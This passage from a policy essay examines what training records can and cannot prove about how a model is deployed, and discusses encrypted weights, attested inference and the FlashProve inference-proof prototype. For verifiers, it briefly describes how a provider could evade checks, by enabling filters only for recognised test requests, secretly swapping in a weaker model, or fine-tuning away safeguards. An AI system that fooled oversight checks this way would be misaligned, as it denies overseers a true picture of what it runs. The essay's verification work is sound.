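plus a few megabytes for their positions. This should be enough for the data-order test in most cases, even if the developer later has to delete the full 8 terabytes. The operator should check the sample against the committed data and store its hash.

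The programs that run the tests belong in the archive too, with their settings and libraries. Once a year, someone other than the developer could restore the files on a clean machine and test the stored model against its own data order. If the expected correlation doesn't appear, there may still be time to find the missing file or ask the people who did the training.

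## What a training record cannot show about deployment and use

Lineage tests can show that a company's model came from job 4417, but the funding body may care more about what the company does with it. A grant could forbid military use, for example, or require the developer to keep a free public service running. Suppose every check on the training record has succeeded. The record still can't settle whether the developer kept such a promise, and the argument for this has four premises:

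1. The record ends when the weights leave the cluster.
2. Anyone who has the weights can copy them without leaving a trace.
3. Running a model takes less hardware than training it, and weaker links between chips.
4. The same weights can serve permitted and forbidden ends.

Two developers could finish identical training runs, then use their models differently, one to translate leaflets for hospitals and the other to translate intercepted messages for an army. Their training records would match in every byte, so no test of the records could tell the two developers apart. The records end before either use begins, and the same weights can do both jobs. The funding body can't solve this by monitoring the service it knows about, because weights can be copied and the forbidden use may take place on another machine.

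### How far each premise holds

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging rules all attach obligations to the computing used for training but not for inference.

The record doesn't have to end there if the weights stay on the cluster. The operator could host the finished model and let the developer's customers send requests to it, so that the workload log would also cover inference. This would take a lot of chip time. One machine with eight chips, running all year, uses

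8 × 24 × 365 = 70,080 GPU-hours,

slightly more than job 4417 itself. The operator would also have to stop the developer from downloading late checkpoints, which are nearly as good as the final model.

Copying a file doesn't change the original, so inspecting the cluster's version doesn't show how many other copies exist. Recording devices on the cluster's cables could detect the first download but not the copies that people make from it. A verifier may be able to recognise a copy that somebody offers to the public, but one on a company's internal network could go unnoticed for years.

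Encryption could make copies of a model's weights useless, though it wouldn't prevent the copying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes chips that encrypt the weights before they leave the chip, so that only specific other chips can decrypt them. The receiving chips could also block the model from running without certain safeguards. The proposal is for future hardware, and the H100s in the fictional run can't do this. Existing trusted execution environments allow a weaker version, in which a server releases the decryption key only to machines that attest to running approved software. This works as long as the machines' owners can't break the environment's protection.

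The premise about hardware is easy to confirm for small models. The 16-bit weights from job 4417 occupy 16 gigabytes and fit on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. To produce a token for a single user, the card has to read all the weights once. It reads about 1 terabyte a second, so it can produce roughly 60 tokens a second without a link to any other chip. At that rate, an army could translate 10,000 pages of 700 tokens each on this one card in about 32 hours.

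Running a larger model takes several cards, but the links between them still don't have to be fast. At 4 bits per weight, Solar Open's 102 billion parameters take up 51 gigabytes, which would fit on three such cards. If each layer produced 8,192 numbers per token, at 2 bytes each, one card would pass only 16 kilobytes per token to the next. By comparison, the chips in the fictional training run have to combine 16 gigabytes of gradients at every step.

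The funding body has some chance of discovering a large forbidden service through cloud bills or electricity use, but little chance of discovering a small one. A service with a million users needs a data centre, and Ansari points out that inference with repeated attempts and long reasoning sometimes takes as much computing as a small training run.

The last premise, that the same weights serve different ends, is strongest for general-purpose models. A specialised model can reveal more about its maker's plans. Shavit lists properties that a verifier could determine from a monitored training run, including whether the training text contains code for cyberattacks and how the model scores on chosen tests. Thousands of labelled aerial photographs of tanks in a record would be good evidence of a military purpose.

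The absence of such data means much less, because the developer can add them later. Fine-tuning the fictional model on a billion tokens would cost about $68. A model can also become more capable without further training, for example when somebody connects it to software tools. According to Ansari, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. A verifier who judged the model by its training record alone could therefore underestimate what it can do in use.

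### Four conditions a funder might set

| Condition | What the training record contributes | What else the funding body needs |
|---|---|---|
| No military use | Possible signs of a military purpose in the data | Contracts, customer records and limits on where the model can run |
| Safeguards kept on | Evidence of safety training, and a hash of the resulting weights | Evidence that the service runs those weights with its filters on |
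| Public-interest service kept running | The identity of the model that the service should run | Regular test requests, and proofs for some of the replies |
| No access for named parties | Only the model's identity | Identity checks on customers, and control of every copy |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could help enforce a ban on military use by restricting a model to known civilian data centres. That guarantee would be valuable, but it only covers where the model runs, and a military officer can send requests to a civilian data centre from anywhere. The paper also considers chips inside weapons that would attest to how the weapon is configured, but it describes preventing anyone from swapping out the chip in a conflict as a very difficult problem. For now, the funding body would have to rely mainly on contracts and the right to inspect customer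 records.

Safeguards can be trained into a model's weights or built into the platform that runs it. A training record can show that a developer trained a model to refuse certain requests, and which weights resulted. Shavit argues that developers who have already paid for such training may prefer to use the safer version. This seems plausible where cost was the main obstacle, but a developer whose customers want the refusals gone can remove them cheaply. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside the model, while controls on the platform can persist.

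Controls outside the model, such as a filter that screens each reply, do not change the model's weights. To check for them, a verifier needs evidence about the serving software or has to send test requests that the filter should block. A provider that recognises the test requests could switch the filter on only for them, so the tests should look like ordinary traffic and come from ordinary accounts.

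The public service is the easiest condition to check, because the developer has promised to provide it at a known address. The funding body can send a request every ten minutes, or 4,320 in a 30-day month. If the grant demands 99% availability, no more than 43 of them may fail. The service might still run on a different model, however. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest provider could answer with a weaker model that uses less computing. To detect such a substitution, the funding body needs evidence about individual replies.

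Excluding named parties requires knowing who the customers are. Ansari contrasts training customers, who are few and book long jobs, with inference customers, whose programs may send enormous numbers of small requests. Monitoring every request also intrudes much further on people's privacy. A banned company could still buy access through an intermediary. If the developer publishes the weights, the exclusion is impossible to enforce, since anyone can download them. A funding body therefore has to choose between excluding particular users and requiring publication of the weights.

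### Records made while the model runs

A service can produce records of its own. For one hour's work, an inference receipt for the fictional model might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Server 3, 8 chips | What other machines ran |
| Time | 4 May 2027, 10:00 to 11:00 | What happened outside that hour |
| Weights | 2c97, the final weights of job 4417 | Whether other copies exist |
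| Work | 310 requests, 240,000 tokens | What the requests were for |
| Account | hospital-12 | Who was using the account |

If only the provider signs the receipt, it is no more reliable than the provider's word. In attested inference, a trusted execution environment loads the weights, hashes them, computes the reply and signs a statement linking the hash to the reply. This takes far less additional computation than a cryptographic proof. But the protection is weaker than it was on the public cluster, because a developer that serves the model from its own hardware has physical access to that hardware.

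Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, though calling them ready assumes that the provider cooperates and that users have limited resources. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has the means to cheat. This matters for the ban on military use because an army would probably run the model on its own machines.

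As with training, receipts are more useful when they account for the chips' full capacity, because little capacity is then left to run an undeclared model. Dean and Larsen's proposed log could store the receipts, but it would cover only the provider's declared machines.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply without relying on trusted hardware. It uses a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further contact with whoever produced it. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, the provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. For a public service, the procedure would be:

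1. The provider computes a commitment to its weights and publishes it.
2. It answers requests as usual, with ordinary fast software.
3. Later, it processes a batch of the requests again and produces a proof for each one.
4. The user checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them per token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give these figures:

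| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One H100, 24 processor cores, about 290 gigabytes of memory |
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes, for a request of 1,024 tokens |
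| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |

At its batch speed, FlashProve needs about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. One reason FlashProve is faster is that its work grows with the model's 17 billion active parameters instead of the full 400 billion.

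At $2 per GPU-hour, proving a million tokens takes about 2.5 GPU-hours and costs $5, while generating them costs 5 to 7 cents. A provider is unlikely to prove everything at that price, but the funding body needs only a sample. Proving one request in 1,000 would increase GPU time by 7% to 9%. As with checks on training segments, 60 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that used another model for 5% of its replies. A single processor thread could check all 60 in 21 minutes. The funding body should choose the requests only after the provider has answered them, which is possible because FlashProve produces its proofs afterwards.

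The prototype accepts requests of at most 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 words, so it couldn't cover a conversation about a long document. A competing system from the company Attestable has a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, though its August benchmarks were alpha results. Storage could also become a burden, since a million FlashProve proofs would take up almost 19 terabytes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs whose size doesn't grow with the depth or complexity of the model.

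Anthropic's team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. These guarantees apply to a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier meant for everyday use gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. No formal tools check the program that produces the proofs. An error there couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could cause honest proofs to fail or leak information about the weights.

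Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress". There are no plans to deploy the system at Anthropic or any other lab, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*. A funding body could ask a developer to experiment with it, but could hardly make it a condition of a grant yet.

### What a proved reply leaves open

Suppose a customer asks the funded model to translate a diesel engine manual, and the provider proves that the committed weights produced the translation. The customer could use it to maintain ambulances or armoured vehicles. The request, the reply and what the proof establishes are the same in both cases, so even a verifier who reads the whole exchange can't tell what the translation is for.

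The proof doesn't identify the customer either. An account name can help if somebody checked the customer's identity and nobody shared the password. A program may also have sent the request on behalf of someone the provider has never dealt with.

Proof that a particular model produced a reply doesn't show what people did with the reply. According to Сизов, Anthropic's researchers suggest using such proofs to check a developer's claim that an advanced cybersecurity model searched its software for flaws. A proof could show that the named model wrote the report, but not that the developer fixed the flaws. Similarly, it couldn't show whether a hospital gave the model's advice to a doctor or acted on it automatically. A regulator would need to know which happened to enforce a ban on automatic medical decisions.

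The proof also covers only one reply from one copy of the model. According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to confirm that chips serve only approved models. To prove every reply, a provider with eight chips serving customers would need roughly 580 to 750 more. Proving a random sample of replies would require far fewer chips, but the regulator would have to sample from all the traffic that left the machines. The regulator would also need separate evidence that no other machine held a copy, because a provider could prove every reply from its public service while an army ran the same model elsewhere.

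### What the training record adds to a deployment claim

Training records do help with claims about deployment by identifying the model a claim is about. On its own, a FlashProve proof shows only that a reply came from weights with a particular fingerprint, not whether those weights came from job 4417. The training record links the fingerprint to the grant, the declared data and any safety tests the developer ran on those weights.

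Somebody has to check this connection because the deployed file is often a converted copy, like the 4-bit version of Maverick that Anthropic used to test FlashProve. As in a lineage dispute, a verifier with the final checkpoint could repeat the conversion. It could then repeat the commitment if it had any random numbers the provider had used. The commitment takes 39 minutes for a model 50 times as large, so it shouldn't be a serious obstacle.

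With this link in place, the funding body could verify that the replies it sampled from the public service on particular dates came from the model it had paid for. Neither kind of record would be enough alone. The link also helps with the condition on safeguards, because good test results are of little value if the service runs a different file from the one that passed.

The training record helps enforce the ban on military use and the exclusion of named parties only after somebody has found a breach. If the model turned up in a captured drone, investigators could trace its weights to job 4417, but the record wouldn't show who had supplied them. The developer could narrow down the source by giving each licensee a slightly different version and recording its hash. But a licensee that expected an investigation could obscure the differences with further training.

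Shavit also favors concentrating on training because enforcing rules on every use through hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit considers highly unacceptable. If a capability would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, it makes more sense to decide whether to fund its development at all, and the training record can help verify that the developer followed that decision.

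A funding body that wants to restrict how a model is used should decide, before job 4417 starts, who will hold the weights. If the operator keeps them and serves the model itself, it can at least check accounts and cut off a customer. If the developer takes the weights, the funding body has to rely on a contract and on somebody reporting a breach.
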